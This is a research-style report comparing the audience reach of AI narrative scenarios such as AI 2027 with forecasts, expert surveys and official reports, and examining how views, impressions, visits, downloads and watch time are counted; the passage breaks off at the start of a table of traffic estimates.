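# How Many People Read AI Scenarios, and How Many Read AI Forecasts

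## What is compared and what counts as reach

Writing about the future of artificial intelligence (AI) includes stories with dates, probability estimates, surveys of specialists and official reports for planners. Since 2025 a few of the stories have drawn very large audiences. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a fictional company that builds superhuman AI in 2027, and a video of the story by the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours has passed ten million views. Official reports rarely draw audiences near that size. The United Nations' *Report of the Mandate Implementation Review* (2025) found that nearly 65% of the reports the UN Secretariat had published in the previous year drew fewer than 2,000 downloads each.

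The size of the gap between those two numbers depends heavily on what is compared. The ten million figure counts video views, and starting a video takes less effort than downloading a document. It is also for one famous success, while the UN figure covers a year's output on every subject the organisation deals with. Writing a story may be a good way to get governments to think about AI, but these numbers don't establish that.

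### Four kinds of work

A narrative scenario describes a possible future as a sequence of dated events, often with characters or a fictional narrator. AI 2027, the standard example, follows a company named OpenBrain from the unreliable AI assistants of mid-2025 to superhuman AI, then splits into two endings, a "race" and a "slowdown".

A quantitative forecast states a probability, date or range for a defined outcome, or projects a measured trend. For example, in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that AI had advanced in 2025 at about 65% of the pace in their own story. They calculated that if that pace held, AI would go from fully automated coding to superintelligence sometime between late 2027 and mid-2029.

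An expert survey asks many specialists the same questions about the future and reports the spread of their answers. AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed AI researchers in late 2023. The median date they gave for AI that matches people in all areas was 20 to 90 years after 2027, depending on how the question defined such AI.

A government foresight report is an official document that sets out possible futures to help public bodies plan. The UK government's AI scenarios for 2030 are an example. According to the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank that works on European policy, the British team used morphological analysis, which involves listing the main uncertainties, giving each a few possible states, combining them, and discarding the combinations that make no sense.

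This report groups forecasts, surveys and foresight reports together as "sober" works. The word describes only their form, since a story may turn out to be closer to the truth than a survey.

The line between stories and sober works is blurry. Kokotajlo and colleagues tried to make their scenario "as concrete and quantitative as possible". They based the plot partly on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people role-play as governments and AI companies, and separate research supplements contain the numerical forecasts behind it. The blogger Scott Alexander then rewrote the scenario in an engaging style. Without his rewrite, it would be close to a quantitative forecast.

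*Advanced AI Possible Futures*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, is also near the border between scenarios and forecasts. The think tank's staff listed 25 factors that might shape AI, kept nine, and treated each as a yes-or-no question, which gives 2⁹ = 512 possible worlds. They discarded the inconsistent, implausible and irrelevant ones and sorted the rest into about ten types. The published work presents five stories. In one of them, AI runs into technical limits, American investment stalls and Europe builds on open-source models.

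Purpose doesn't separate scenarios from forecasts either, because scenarios differ in their aims. The AI 2027 team said its goal was predictive accuracy. Citrini Research's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* is an investment firm's imaginary memo from June 2028 about an economy in which AI agents have replaced white-collar workers. It opens by calling itself "a scenario, not a prediction". *Europe 2031* (Juijn, Petropoulos and colleagues, 2026), a novella-like story, carries a similar disclaimer. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) returned to the scenario form in *AI 2040* to offer a recommendation.

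Form is therefore the workable test. A work is a narrative scenario if its main document narrates dated events in sequence, regardless of its appendices or publisher. By this test, AI 2027 is a story with forecasts attached. The think tank's five futures are also stories, though their intended readers are policymakers.

### Five levels of reach

Reach is the number of people a work gets to, and a reach figure means little without the level of contact it counts. Most of the evidence falls into five levels: exposed, visited, read, cited and used.

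People are exposed to a work when it, or a post about it, appears on their screen. Most platform views count as exposure. According to *About view counts*, a page by the social network X, a post gains a view whenever a logged-in user, including its author, views it anywhere on the site. X states in its notes for developers that one user who sees a post twice makes two impressions, so the total is not a count of separate people.

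Since August 24, 2026, YouTube has counted a view from the first frame, even if the video started by itself because the viewer's cursor rested on a thumbnail (YouTube, 2026). Before that, it counted only people who clicked or stayed past the first seconds, and it still reports that number as "engaged views". A YouTube view used to be closer to a visit and now measures exposure. 80,000 Hours reported its ten million views before the change.

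A visit means that someone opened the page or the file. Website owners usually count unique visitors, meaning browsers or devices that each count once in a given period. This only roughly measures the number of people, since a reader with a phone and a laptop may count twice. Downloads represent the same level of reach as visits. UN Secretary-General António Guterres cautioned that "downloading doesn't necessarily mean reading" when he introduced the UN's figures in a briefing published as *Secretary-General Presents More-Focused, Digital-Driven ‘Life-Cycle’ Approach to Improve UN Mandate Implementation*.

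When most people ask about a work's audience, they mean the people who read a substantial part of it. For texts, this is the level of reach with the poorest data. Video has better data because watch time, the total hours people played a video, at least gives more weight to viewers who stayed to the end than to those who left after ten seconds.

Citations are public and dated, but an author can cite a work after reading only its summary. Citations are much rarer than downloads. In *Which World Bank Reports Are Widely Read?*, Doemeland and Trevino found that more than 31% of the World Bank's policy reports had no downloads and almost 87% had no citations. So more than half of the reports were downloaded at least once but never cited.

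Use means that the work changed or supported a decision. This is the hardest level to observe, and the evidence tends to be indirect. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that Citrini's memo may have partly caused a fall in share prices, which would mean that investors sold because of it. Even indirect evidence is rare for politicians. Pearl (2026), in *Yet Another Piece of AI-Pilled Speculative Fiction Has Gone Dangerously Viral*, notes that the US vice president says he read AI 2027. That counts as reading, but it doesn't show whether AI 2027 affected his decisions.

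Fewer people usually use a work than are exposed to it, but a work can skip levels. *Of report downloads and impact*, the World Bank's reply to press coverage of the Doemeland and Trevino study, pointed out that reports without downloads had still gone to the government clients who commissioned them, and that people often passed them on by email or on paper. Similarly, a minister can use a scenario without ever opening the page if an adviser reads it and puts two paragraphs of it into a briefing.

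A number at one level can't be compared directly with a number at another because the conversion rate between them is usually unknown and varies from work to work. Suppose a post about a story appears on screens a million times, while a survey report gets 6,000 downloads. If one display in 200 leads to a visit, the story gets 5,000 visits, slightly fewer than the report's downloads. If the rate is one in 20, it gets 50,000, far more than the report's downloads.

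Some analysts try to do the conversion explicitly. *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, an analysis posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses this formula:

Quality-adjusted viewer minutes = views × video length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm

The first three terms are measurements. The other three are weights based on judgement, covering the quality of the audience, the fidelity of the message and how well the message aligns with what the analyst wants people to hear. A reader who disagrees with the weights can change them.

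More often, writers turn views into readers by accident, through their choice of verb. The newsletter writer Linas, in *The 2035 Global Intelligence Crisis*, reported that 16 million people "read" Citrini's memo on X. That number probably comes from X's public counter, which counts how many times a post is displayed, including repeat views, and doesn't measure how many people opened the memo.

### Three conditions of a fair comparison

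Comparing two figures at the same level is fair only if they also use the same unit and time window and both describe typical works.

The comparison should be between individual documents, but it is easy to switch to totals, as the World Bank did in its reply to the study. The study had found that many reports had no downloads, and the Bank answered that its knowledge content as a whole had received more than 3.4 million downloads in two years. Both statements can be true, so the total doesn't rebut the finding. Research organisations often publish only totals. Epoch AI (2026), which tracks trends in AI, reported that it put out over a hundred works in 2025 and more than doubled its reach, which doesn't show how widely any single forecast was read.

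The comparison can also be skewed in favor of stories. AI 2027 exists as a website, a PDF, an audio version and a video made by someone else, and its authors gave interviews about it. *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism*, by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the story, reports that 166,000 people watched one of those interviews. Comparing the total for all of these with the downloads of a single survey PDF would inflate the story's lead.

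Audiences arrive at different speeds, so reach should be compared over equal periods after publication, such as the first month or the first two years. The AI Futures Project counted almost a million visitors within weeks of publication, whereas Doemeland and Trevino studied four years of downloads and citations. The counting rule also has to stay the same. According to Search Engine Journal's *YouTube Changes How It Counts Views On Long-Form & Live*, public view counts are expected to go up under the new rule, so a video from late 2026 could show more views than one from 2025 even if nobody watched it for longer.

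People most often break the condition about typical works. Journalists write about stories that went viral, and Pearl's examples (AI 2027, Citrini's memo and Europe 2031) were all hits. Yitzi's *An Optimistic 2027 Timeline* is a less famous response to AI 2027, in which a market crash, a conflict over Taiwan and public protest delay everything. Comparisons seldom include stories like this, but they count even the dullest official reports in the average by default.

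An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose that only five AI stories and five sober reports exist, with these visits in their first year:

| Rank | Stories | Reports |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 80,000 |
| 2 | 20,000 | 15,000 |
| 3 | 4,000 | 2,000 |
| 4 | 3,000 | 2,000 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The reports have 100,000 visits between them, an average of 20,000. The most successful story has 50 times as many visits as the average report, but only 12.5 times as many as the most successful report. The median story has twice as many as the median report, 4,000 against 2,000. An author choosing between the two forms can't know whether the result will be a hit, so they should expect the ratio to be closer to 2 than to 50.

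Comparing the most-read scenarios with the most-read forecasts is also fair, and for some purposes better, because a busy official is far more likely to come across the most-read piece than the median one. Comparing the most-read pieces of one kind with typical pieces of the other is misleading.

### Who holds the figures

Almost all audience data comes from people with a stake in it. Authors and publishers hold the statistics for their own websites and release the ones they like. The AI Futures Project (2025) cited about a million unique visitors in an appeal for $1.9–4.7 million in donations, and Epoch AI announced its growing reach in the same sentence as the ten million dollars it had raised. These groups openly want a large audience. A comment on the AI Futures Project's blog, apparently from a member of the team, ranks being correct first, engaging a wide audience second and targeting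 powerful groups perhaps third. These interests don't make the numbers false, but they give authors little reason to publish the traffic of a story that drew few readers.

The bias can also run the other way. Guterres presented the UN's low download counts while proposing fewer and better-designed reports, and the low counts supported his proposal.

Platforms hold the view counts and define what counts as a view. In March 2025, YouTube loosened its definition for Shorts, its brief vertical videos. Tubefilter (2025), a trade publication, explained that the company needed to show advertisers that Shorts had as much impact as rival formats. The public sees the looser count, but YouTube still pays creators according to stricter measures of engagement.

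Measurement firms fill gaps with estimates, which they sell to companies and press offices. *X Insights metrics* (2026), a customer's question on the user forum of one such firm, Meltwater, quotes the firm's definition of "estimated reach": the combined followers of every account that mentioned a subject, with duplicates removed. If an account with 400,000 followers posts a link in the middle of the night, all 400,000 are included in the estimate. The result is a potential audience, which is even further from readership than exposure is, but clients who want to show that a campaign worked have little reason to object to it.

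Outsiders mostly have to ask creators for their audience figures. For *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, the analyst messaged video makers for their numbers, and those who replied usually sent screenshots. The United Nations has proposed publishing download statistics for every one of its own reports, popular or not, which would be better. No single publisher could do the same for AI stories, because they come from many separate authors.

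## Visits, views and watch time of well-known AI scenarios

### Visits to AI 2027

AI 2027 went online on April 3, 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues reported early figures of almost a million visitors to the website and 166,000 viewers of an interview that Kokotajlo and Scott Alexander gave to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. The figures come from a light-hearted blog post that Alexander says, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, he wrote or co-wrote. The post gives no exact count, end date or counting method, and the next sentence is a joke about invitations to "something like a million podcasts". It's best to treat the million as a round number from people who had seen the site's statistics.

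Near the end of 2025, the nonprofit that designed the website reported a much larger total for the year, about 5 million unique users and 10 million page views. If both groups counted visitors the same way, about four-fifths of the year's visitors came after the first few weeks. Other people kept making videos about the story for months, which probably added to the traffic.

AI 2027's ten million page views among five million users average two each. LessWrong, a discussion forum run by the same nonprofit, had 4.2 million users and 22 million page views that year, or about five each. People click around more on a forum than on a site built around one story, so the comparison doesn't show that visitors to AI 2027 were less interested. Page views also don't measure how much of the story people read. It is 71 pages long as a PDF, and someone who spends an hour on it can add the same single page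 view as someone who leaves after a paragraph.

The nonprofit also estimated that around 100 million people had read or watched other people's news stories, videos or social media posts about AI 2027. This estimate is much less reliable. The two most popular videos had about 9 million and 4 million views at the time. The other 87 million would have to come from several hundred news stories and from smaller videos and posts, whose total audience nobody has counted. Anyone who saw three of these items would also be counted three times unless the estimate corrected for overlap. The nonprofit published the estimate in an appeal for donations.

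Even the better figure tends to grow when people repeat it. When Kokotajlo appeared on the 80,000 Hours podcast, the host said that something like a million people had visited the page in the first few weeks. The announcement for the same episode said that more than a million people had read it.

### Watch time of the 80,000 Hours video

80,000 Hours has published more detail about its video than anyone has about the website. By late December 2025, the video had 8.9 million views and 1.4 million hours of watch time, and the average view covered 29% of it. (The organisation dated the figures December 2024, an evident slip, since the story didn't exist yet.) The time per view follows from the first two numbers:

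1.4 million hours × 60 ÷ 8.9 million views ≈ 9.4 minutes per view

Multiplying the views by 29% gives about 2.6 million, so the total watch time equals that of about 2.6 million complete viewings. We can roughly check this using the video's length. Its soundtrack takes up just under 35 minutes of 80,000 Hours' podcast episode with Kokotajlo, and dividing the watch time by 35 minutes gives 2.4 million complete viewings. Rounding in the published figures probably explains most of the difference.

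Unless people replayed parts of the video, 2.6 million is the most views that can have run from start to finish. The actual number could be much lower. The same average could come from 29% of viewers watching everything while the rest left at once, or from every viewer leaving after ten minutes, in which case nobody would have seen the ending. A retention curve, which plots how many people are still watching at each moment, would show how many reached the end.

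Whether 29% is good depends on the length of the video. A podcaster who commented on *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* wrote that people watch about 40% of a good 12-minute video of his, or roughly five minutes, but only 12% of his most popular podcasts. If the 166,000 people who watched Patel's roughly three-hour interview also stayed for 12% of it, they saw almost 22 minutes each. These figures suggest that people watch a smaller share of long recordings but spend more minutes on them. The 80,000 Hours video is in between on both measures.

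Only about 4% of the video's traffic came from outside YouTube, even though 80,000 Hours had announced it in a newsletter to 500,000 people. The view count therefore partly measures how often YouTube showed the video to people. YouTube does this more for videos that people click on and keep watching, while a document on a government website gets no such promotion.

### What 80 million views on X measured

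The largest audience figure for any recent piece of writing about AI's future is the view count of Matt Shumer's essay "Something Big Is Happening". Shumer, who runs a company that makes an AI writing assistant, posted the essay of about 5,000 words on X on February 10, 2026. In a shortened version for Fortune, *Something big is happening in AI*, Shumer (2026) compared the moment with February 2020, when few people had noticed the coronavirus. He wrote that AI now did the technical part of his job, warned readers with office jobs that they were next, and advised them to practise with AI for an hour a day. The essay is neither a scenario nor a forecast in the sense used here, and it contains predictions but no sequence of dated future events. It is useful here because many people recorded its view count and then described it in different ways.

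Shumer's post passed 20 million views within 24 hours and stood at 65 million after two days, according to *“Something Big Is Happening” Is Worth Reading, Not Swallowing Whole*, a newsletter article from the same week. *Guy Who Wrote Viral AI Post Wasn’t Trying to Scare You* (2026) put it at 73 million that Thursday morning, but warned that X's metrics are "not-always-reliable". Wikipedia's *Something Big Is Happening* gives a total of more than 80 million, so roughly nine-tenths of the views came in about two days. AI 2027's website got most of its 2025 visitors after the first burst, so a comparison of the two after one week would have favoured Shumer far more than a comparison after a year.

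X's public view counter records impressions. When the company, then called Twitter, introduced the counter in December 2022, its owner, Elon Musk, corrected his own description of it with the words "Meant to say impressions". According to Kapwing's *How to See Twitter View Count and What It Means*, most services record a view only after someone has stayed for a few seconds, whereas impressions include users who scroll past without stopping. Since a 5,000-word essay doesn't fit on a phone screen, an impression of Shumer's post could be just a glimpse of the title and the opening.

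Repeat views increase the number further. In *Living in the Petri Dish of the Future*, Malik (2026) says that the essay kept appearing in his feed and that he started and stopped reading it a dozen times before he finished it. If he did this on X, he may have added more than a dozen views by himself. He was also sure that very few people had read all of it, though he had no data on this.

X's view count also excludes readers who aren't logged in and views of posts embedded on other websites. Fortune published its version of the essay the day after the original, and Shumer put a longer one on his own website. The 80 million is higher than the number of people who saw the post on X, but it leaves out an unknown number who read the essay elsewhere.

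Writers who repeated X's view count rarely described it accurately. Pavón wrote in *A response to Matt Shumer's AI Essay* that people had "read" the post over 70 million times, and Lanos wrote in *Something Big Is Happening* that it had been "downloaded" more than 80 million times. SmarterX's *An AI Insider's Warning Reached 72+ Million* equated 72 million views with more than a third of the platform's users, which is right only if each view came from a different person. If viewers saw the post three times on average, it reached 24 million people, or a little over a ninth of users by the same estimate of the platform's size.

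No public data show how many people opened the essay and kept reading. The closest research is on people who share links. *Sharing without clicking on news in social media* (Sundar and colleagues, 2024) analysed more than 35 million public Facebook posts with links from 2017 to 2020. About 75% of shares came from users who hadn't clicked on the link first. This was more common with politically extreme articles and articles that matched the user's politics, and partisans did it more than neutral users.

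The 75% figure can't simply be subtracted from Shumer's count, because the study covers one platform, in years before the essay, and X users could read the essay without following a link to another site. The researchers think their result probably applies to other platforms, but they didn't test that. The study also covers people who cared enough about a link to share it. The many more who scrolled past a link presumably opened it even less often. Full reads were therefore probably a small minority of the essay's views, though the study doesn't establish what fraction.

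### Putting a value on a viewer's minute

Watch time is a better measure than views, but it counts a minute watched by a teenager the same as one watched by a legislator. In September 2025, Marcus Abramovitch, who advises a funding platform on grants, tried to correct for this in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* by multiplying watch time by three weights to get "quality-adjusted viewer minutes".

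Abramovitch collected view counts and video lengths from YouTube with a short program. He used creators' own data for the share of each video that people watched, and assumed 33% where they sent none. He had first guessed 50% for the channel AI Species, but its creator told him that 30–35% was more realistic and sent the raw data.

The first weight, Qa, measures audience quality. A random sample of humanity scores 1. Viewers score higher if they have more influence or money, or are about to choose a career. Abramovitch suggests an audience of only the US president might score as much as a billion, but he expects most real audiences to score between 1 and 10.

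Qf, for fidelity, measures how important a video's intended message is and how well the video conveys it, relative to an average video by Robert Miles, a long-standing YouTuber on AI safety. If an analyst values four minutes of another video as much as one minute of an average Miles video, the other video has a Qf of 1/4.

The last weight, Qm, measures how well a video's message agrees with the analyst's own, from −1 to 1. An analyst who most wants viewers to take up careers in AI safety, and likes calls to pause AI half as much, gives a video calling for a pause 0.5. A video urging faster AI development might get −1. Since the terms are multiplied, a negative Qm makes the whole score negative, and a larger audience lowers it further.

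By late 2025, the 80,000 Hours video had 1.4 million watch hours, or 84 million viewer minutes. Assuming an ordinary audience (Qa = 1), half the fidelity of a Miles video, and half agreement with its message (Qm = 0.5), that is 84 × 1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 21 million quality-adjusted minutes. A critic who considers the story needlessly frightening might set Qm at −0.5 and keep the other weights, which would give −21 million.

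Abramovitch then divided by cost and found that good AI safety channels produced around 150–300 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar. Paying people the world's average income to watch videos would buy about 10 unadjusted minutes per dollar. The 80,000 Hours video cost about $160,000 including staff time, so it produced more than 500 unadjusted minutes per dollar. The cost is also partly a judgement, since Abramovitch had earlier estimated $126,000 for the same video.

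The podcaster who supplied the watch percentages above also made the most detailed objections. He had a reason to look for errors, because the ranking had placed his own work low, but the ones he found were serious. Abramovitch had credited the podcast of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from technology, with 17 million views. That was the total for the institute's whole channel. About 12 million of those views came from three videos about autonomous weapons and nuclear war, and the podcast episodes had about 1 million. The estimate also assumed that people watched 33% of a podcast rather than 12%. If both corrections are right and the episodes are of similar length, the estimate of viewer minutes was too high by a factor of 17 × (33 ÷ 12), or nearly 50.

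He also complained that some podcasts buy advertising to get views, which adds minutes from people who never chose to watch. He suggested checking the ratio of likes to views. A podcast with 20,000 views and 50 likes has a ratio of 0.25%, which by his estimate is 20 to 40 times too low for an unpromoted video. The 80,000 Hours video has about 363,000 likes, or 4% of its views. That ratio doesn't prove the video had no advertising, but it makes it unlikely that most of the views came from adverts.

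He also criticized the weights. Abramovitch had given Miles's channel a quality score 60 times as high as his own, although one of his most popular videos was an interview with Miles. Such a gap is hard to defend when Miles is explaining the same ideas on both channels. Readers can enter their own weights, so the formula can't settle an argument between people with different values. 80,000 Hours had the same difficulty comparing its videos with its website. It thought an hour of video could reasonably be worth anywhere from a third to a three-hundredth of an hour of reading. On that range, the AI 2027 video's 1.4 million watch hours were worth between about 4,700 and 470,000 hours of reading.

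Even if everyone agreed on the weights, the formula would still assume that effects grow in proportion to minutes, whereas a viewer's hundredth minute probably changes their mind less than the first. Abramovitch replied to this criticism that long works are more likely than very short ones to make people act. Both points could be right, but neither is a reason to treat minutes as a measure of action. When the YouTube channel Siliconversations made a short video telling people to email their representatives about AI, at most 80,000 views led to more than 2,000 emails, or at least one for every 40 views. A much more polished video by Rational Animations, made with the same campaign group, had about 1.4 million views but reportedly led to many fewer emails. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the first video was about almost nothing except sending the email, but it does show that a video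 with about 18 times the views can produce less of a particular effect.

80,000 Hours said it lacked good data on who watches its videos and whether they change what viewers do.

### Bots, repeat visits and AI summaries

Website traffic has become harder to interpret since AI agents began browsing. Google Analytics recorded almost twice as many LessWrong users in 2025 as in 2024, but the head of the nonprofit that runs the site warned that agents had made the tool much less reliable. He guessed that it overstated the increase by a factor of about two.

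If users rose from about 2.2 million to 4.2 million and half of the increase was false, about a million of the 4.2 million, or nearly a quarter, weren't people. Applying the same share to AI 2027's 5 million users would leave about 3.8 million. The real share could be quite different, since the two sites attract different traffic and the one-half figure was a guess. But AI 2027 probably had many automated visits, because it became well known during the year in which agents spread.

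Some of those visits do reach a person. An agent may open the page because its user asked for the main points of AI 2027, though that user may see only a paragraph. Visits by programs that copy text to train a model reach nobody.

People who follow a story in several formats also inflate the combined totals. A maker of AI videos described how he followed AI 2027. He first heard the Patel interview, then read the full text while listening to the audio version, then watched a video by AI Species and later the one by 80,000 Hours. He thought he understood the story better each time, but adding up the separate audience totals could count him at least four times.

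AI summaries can make counts too low. Someone who asks a chatbot what happens in AI 2027 may learn the plot without the website, YouTube or X recording anything. After Shumer's essay spread, a user of another social network posted an AI-written summary for people who didn't want to read the original, and anyone who read only the summary didn't add to the essay's count on X. But language models also seem to send hundreds to thousands of people to LessWrong every day, according to the forum's operator. Nobody has published figures showing which effect is larger for AI scenarios.

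### Most versions draw few people

The well-known totals hide how small the audience was for most versions of AI 2027. Researchers who searched Chinese-language websites for coverage, mainly from April 4 to 7, 2025, described nine items, including news articles, videos, blog posts and a discussion thread. The website itself was accessible in China without special software. They gave view counts for four of the items:

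| Item | Views |
| --- | --- |
| Discussion thread on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site | 155,480 |
| Subtitled excerpt from the Patel interview on Bilibili, a video site | 844 |
| Video walkthrough of the story on Bilibili | 105 |
| Short retelling on Juejin, a site for programmers | 24 |

The thread accounts for more than 99% of these views. The average is about 39,000 and the median is about 475. A blog post on Tencent News, one of the items without a view count, had one like and one comment.

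These figures cover only the first couple of weeks and omit the item with the largest potential audience, a news article about AI 2027 that appeared on two major sites, Sina Finance and The Paper. Neither site shows how many people read it. Including the article could raise the total a lot, but most of the items would still have very small audiences.

The people who did see the coverage often got a different story. The timeline in the Sina article and several other items left out everything to do with China, although the race between China and the United States is central to much of the original plot. A complete total for Chinese readers would therefore include many who had never come across one of the story's main ideas. More than one writer also gave the story's length as 76 pages instead of 71, which suggests they copied from each other.

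English-language audiences also vary enormously in size, and creators are bad at predicting which works will succeed. 80,000 Hours expected its AI 2027 video to get 15,000 to 50,000 views, and it got almost 180 times the upper figure.

Likes on the AI Futures Project blog show a similar, smaller spread. The announcement of AI 2040, the group's second big scenario, had 200 likes in autumn 2026, while a forecast of Chinese progress in chip-making machines had 37. A technical update to the group's forecasting model had 188, nearly as many as the scenario announcement, but likes on a blog come mostly from people who already follow it.

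## Downloads and visits of forecasts, expert surveys and government reports

The groups that publish forecasts, surveys and official reports on AI rarely say how many people open them. The best data on official reports come from the World Bank, for reports on subjects such as Vietnam's economy and Malaysia's productivity. The data are still a useful place to start because they include reports that few people downloaded as well as popular ones.

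### Downloads of World Bank reports

In 2014 Doemeland and Trevino examined the World Bank's policy reports from fiscal years 2008 to 2012, which were published studies of a country's or industry's problems and some published technical advice. Many of the 2,020 documents were translations or parts of a series with a shared budget, so the researchers merged them into 1,611 reports.

To count downloads, they wrote a script that collected the web address of each report's PDF from Documents & Reports, a public database of more than 130,000 Bank documents. They then looked up each address in Omniture, the software the Bank used to record activity on its website. From this they learned how often and when people had downloaded each report, but not where those people were.

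By this count, nobody had downloaded 517 of the reports (32%). Almost 40% had between 1 and 100 downloads, 13% had more than 250, and only 25 reports had more than 1,000. The average was 110, though more than two-thirds of the reports had 100 or fewer. The most popular was a report on Vietnam with 2,955 downloads, a third of them for the Vietnamese version.

Some of the unread reports were new. Of the reports from 2012, 41% had no downloads, compared with 29% of those from 2008. Downloads also tended to fall with age, from 1.6 a day in a report's first year to 0.4 in its third. These rates probably describe the more popular reports, because 1.6 a day is 584 a year, too many to be the average for all 1,611. Downloads of a few reports rose with age, and one report had 544 in its third year, more than in its first two years combined.

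The citation results are less reliable. Doemeland and Trevino used Google Scholar, which covers government and think-tank documents as well as journals but didn't list 410 of the reports. Of the 1,201 it did list, almost 88% (1,054) had no citations, although the figure in the study's abstract is almost 87%. Counting the 410 missing reports as uncited would raise the share to 91%.

Google Scholar may have missed a lot. *The World Bank's policy reports in Google Scholar* (Martín-Martín, Ayllón and colleagues, 2014) found that it listed only 17.1% of the documents in the Bank's open online repository. Of those, 60% had at least one citation. The repository also holds books, journal articles and working papers, which researchers cite more than country reports, so the two results don't contradict each other. But the 60% is a bad estimate for the whole repository, because it leaves out more than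 four-fifths of the documents.

### The Bank's reply

The study got a lot of press, some of which implied that most of the Bank's reports went unused. The World Bank replied that the researchers had studied only certain technical, country-specific and sector-specific reports, and only through one database. Some of those reports were online because the Bank's transparency policy required it, and were never meant for a wide audience. Reports meant to inform public debate, about half of the total, had significantly more downloads.

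A fair objection to the headline "nobody reads World Bank reports" is that a study of how to keep girls in school in one country may need only a dozen readers, if they run that country's education ministry.

The Open Knowledge Repository, which the Bank cited as a channel the study missed, can't explain many of the missing downloads, because it opened in April 2012 and the study's period ended that June. The Bank said people had downloaded more than 3 million documents from the repository in two years, which isn't many for a collection that held about 15,400 documents in June 2014. That is an average of roughly 195 downloads per document, with the same kind of imbalance between popular documents and the rest.

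A more serious problem may be that the software undercounted downloads. Web analytics tools of this type often record clicks on a download link but miss people who open a PDF directly from a search engine. If the Bank's setup worked that way, some of the 517 reports did have readers.

The Bank also cited a survey in which more than three-quarters of government clients said that a report had led to a change in policies, regulations or institutions. Use matters more than downloads, so this result would be impressive if it were reliable. However, clients answered that question for only 113 of 210 projects, and project leaders could choose whom to ask, so they were unlikely to pick officials who had ignored the report.

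### From World Bank reports to AI reports

The United Nations figures are more recent and much higher. Most of the UN Secretariat's reports had fewer than 2,000 downloads in a year, but the top 5% had at least 5,500. According to NDTV's *UN Report Reveals That United Nations Reports Are Not Widely Read*, Secretary-General Guterres said that one in five had fewer than 1,000. The UN's own review gives 10% instead, in what looks like a leftover editing note.

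On either figure, at least four-fifths of UN reports passed 1,000 downloads within about a year, while only 2% of the World Bank's did so over several years. The UN has delegations from nearly every country that need to read its reports for meetings, and more people and programs download documents now than in 2012, but nobody has measured how much each of these contributes to the gap. Because the two bodies' download counts differ so much, neither one's typical count is a good guess for a report on AI.

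The pattern of downloads is more likely to hold for AI reports than the exact numbers are. In both collections, a few documents were downloaded many times more than the rest, and at the World Bank, documents for the public were downloaded more than documents for one client. We should therefore expect a high-profile AI report for a general audience to get far more downloads than a technical annex on, say, computing capacity in one country. The World Bank study is not evidence that a third of AI reports have no readers.

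There appear to be no published download or visitor figures for the International AI Safety Report, a review of the science by an international group of experts, or for the UK Government Office for Science's AI scenarios. The same is true of work on the future of AI by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the European Union. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys specialists and "superforecasters" (people with excellent records in past forecasting contests), doesn't seem to publish audience figures for its expert panels either.

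The lack of published figures doesn't show that few people read these reports. Official bodies have less need than a donor-funded group to advertise their traffic, and readers may find the same report on several government websites. But the International AI Safety Report has no published audience figure, so a claim that an AI story has, for example, a hundred times the report's audience can't be checked against published figures.

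Metaculus (2025), a website where volunteers estimate the probability of future events, has released participation figures for its forecasting contests. More than 17,000 people registered for a contest it ran with the investment firm Bridgewater, and over 3,000 joined a series with the blogger Scott Alexander. Neither figure measures how many people look up Metaculus's forecasts about AI. Entering a contest takes more effort than opening a page, so entrants are a more committed audience than the same number of visitors. Bridgewater entrants also had reasons to come besides the forecasts, since the contest offered $25,000 in prizes and had led to jobs for top performers the year before.

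### Epoch AI's visitors

Epoch AI is the main exception to this lack of published figures. It reported 987,000 active users of its website in 2025, 4.3 times as many as in 2024, and 10,300 newsletter subscribers at the end of the year. It also had 31,000 followers on X. It published more than a hundred works, including 40 newsletter issues, 38 short analyses built around a graph, and 14 reports and papers.

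Epoch published 30% fewer reports and papers than in 2024 and many more short works, while its site's audience quadrupled. Interest in AI was rising anyway, so it is hard to say how much the short formats helped.

The most visited page was the landing page of Epoch's benchmarking hub, which compares current AI models by their test scores and isn't a forecast. People may go there to decide which model to use, or because someone linked to it in an argument about which company is ahead. The closest to a forecast among Epoch's big projects of the year was "AI in 2030", a report that projects trends in computing power, data and electricity to the end of the decade. Epoch gives no separate figure for the report, but the hub had at most 987,000 users, so the report must have had fewer, and probably far fewer.

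A website's most visited page can be unrepresentative of its owners' work. At The Scholarly Kitchen, a blog about academic publishing, the most-read post of 2025 was a four-year-old item about the phrase "dead as a doornail". *The Year in Review* (2026) attributed this to a quirk of search engines. The blog's editor also described large spikes in traffic from Ireland and Germany, apparently from bots collecting text to train AI. Without these spikes, traffic was about the same as the year before. Epoch doesn't say whether it removed bots from its count, so some of its growth could also come from them.

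Epoch had 987,000 users in a year, while Kokotajlo and colleagues reported that AI 2027 had "almost a million" visitors in a few weeks. The units are similar, since both figures are probably counts of browsers or devices. If "a few weeks" means four, AI 2027 averaged about 250,000 visitors a week, 13 times Epoch's average of 19,000.

That comparison is unfair to Epoch because it sets the story's launch against an ordinary week on a research site. A comparison over the whole of 2025 is fairer. AI 2027 had about 5 million users that year, roughly five times Epoch's total, even though it only came out in April. But Epoch's total covers everything on its website, so the story's lead over any single Epoch forecast must be larger than five to one, by an unknown amount.

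### Estimates from traffic firms

When a website doesn't publish its traffic figures, researchers and journalists often use estimates from firms such as Similarweb, one of the best known. These firms collect browsing data from a sample of people, for example through browser extensions and apps that report which pages their users visit. They also buy data from partners such as internet providers, or exchange data with them, and some website owners share their own statistics. The firms then use a statistical model to estimate traffic for the whole population.

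Traffic to small websites is harder to estimate. Suppose a firm observes one in every thousand visits. If a site has 1.8 million visits a month, the firm sees about 1,800 of them, and the random error is around 2%. If a site has 35,000 visits, the firm sees about 35, and the error is around 17%. A larger sample reduces random error but not bias in who is sampled. People who work on AI may well be less willing than others to install software that reports their browsing, which would make the sample behind every estimate for an AI site unrepresentative.

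Similarweb (2025) published these estimates for October 2025:

| Website | Visits | Global rank | Average visit |
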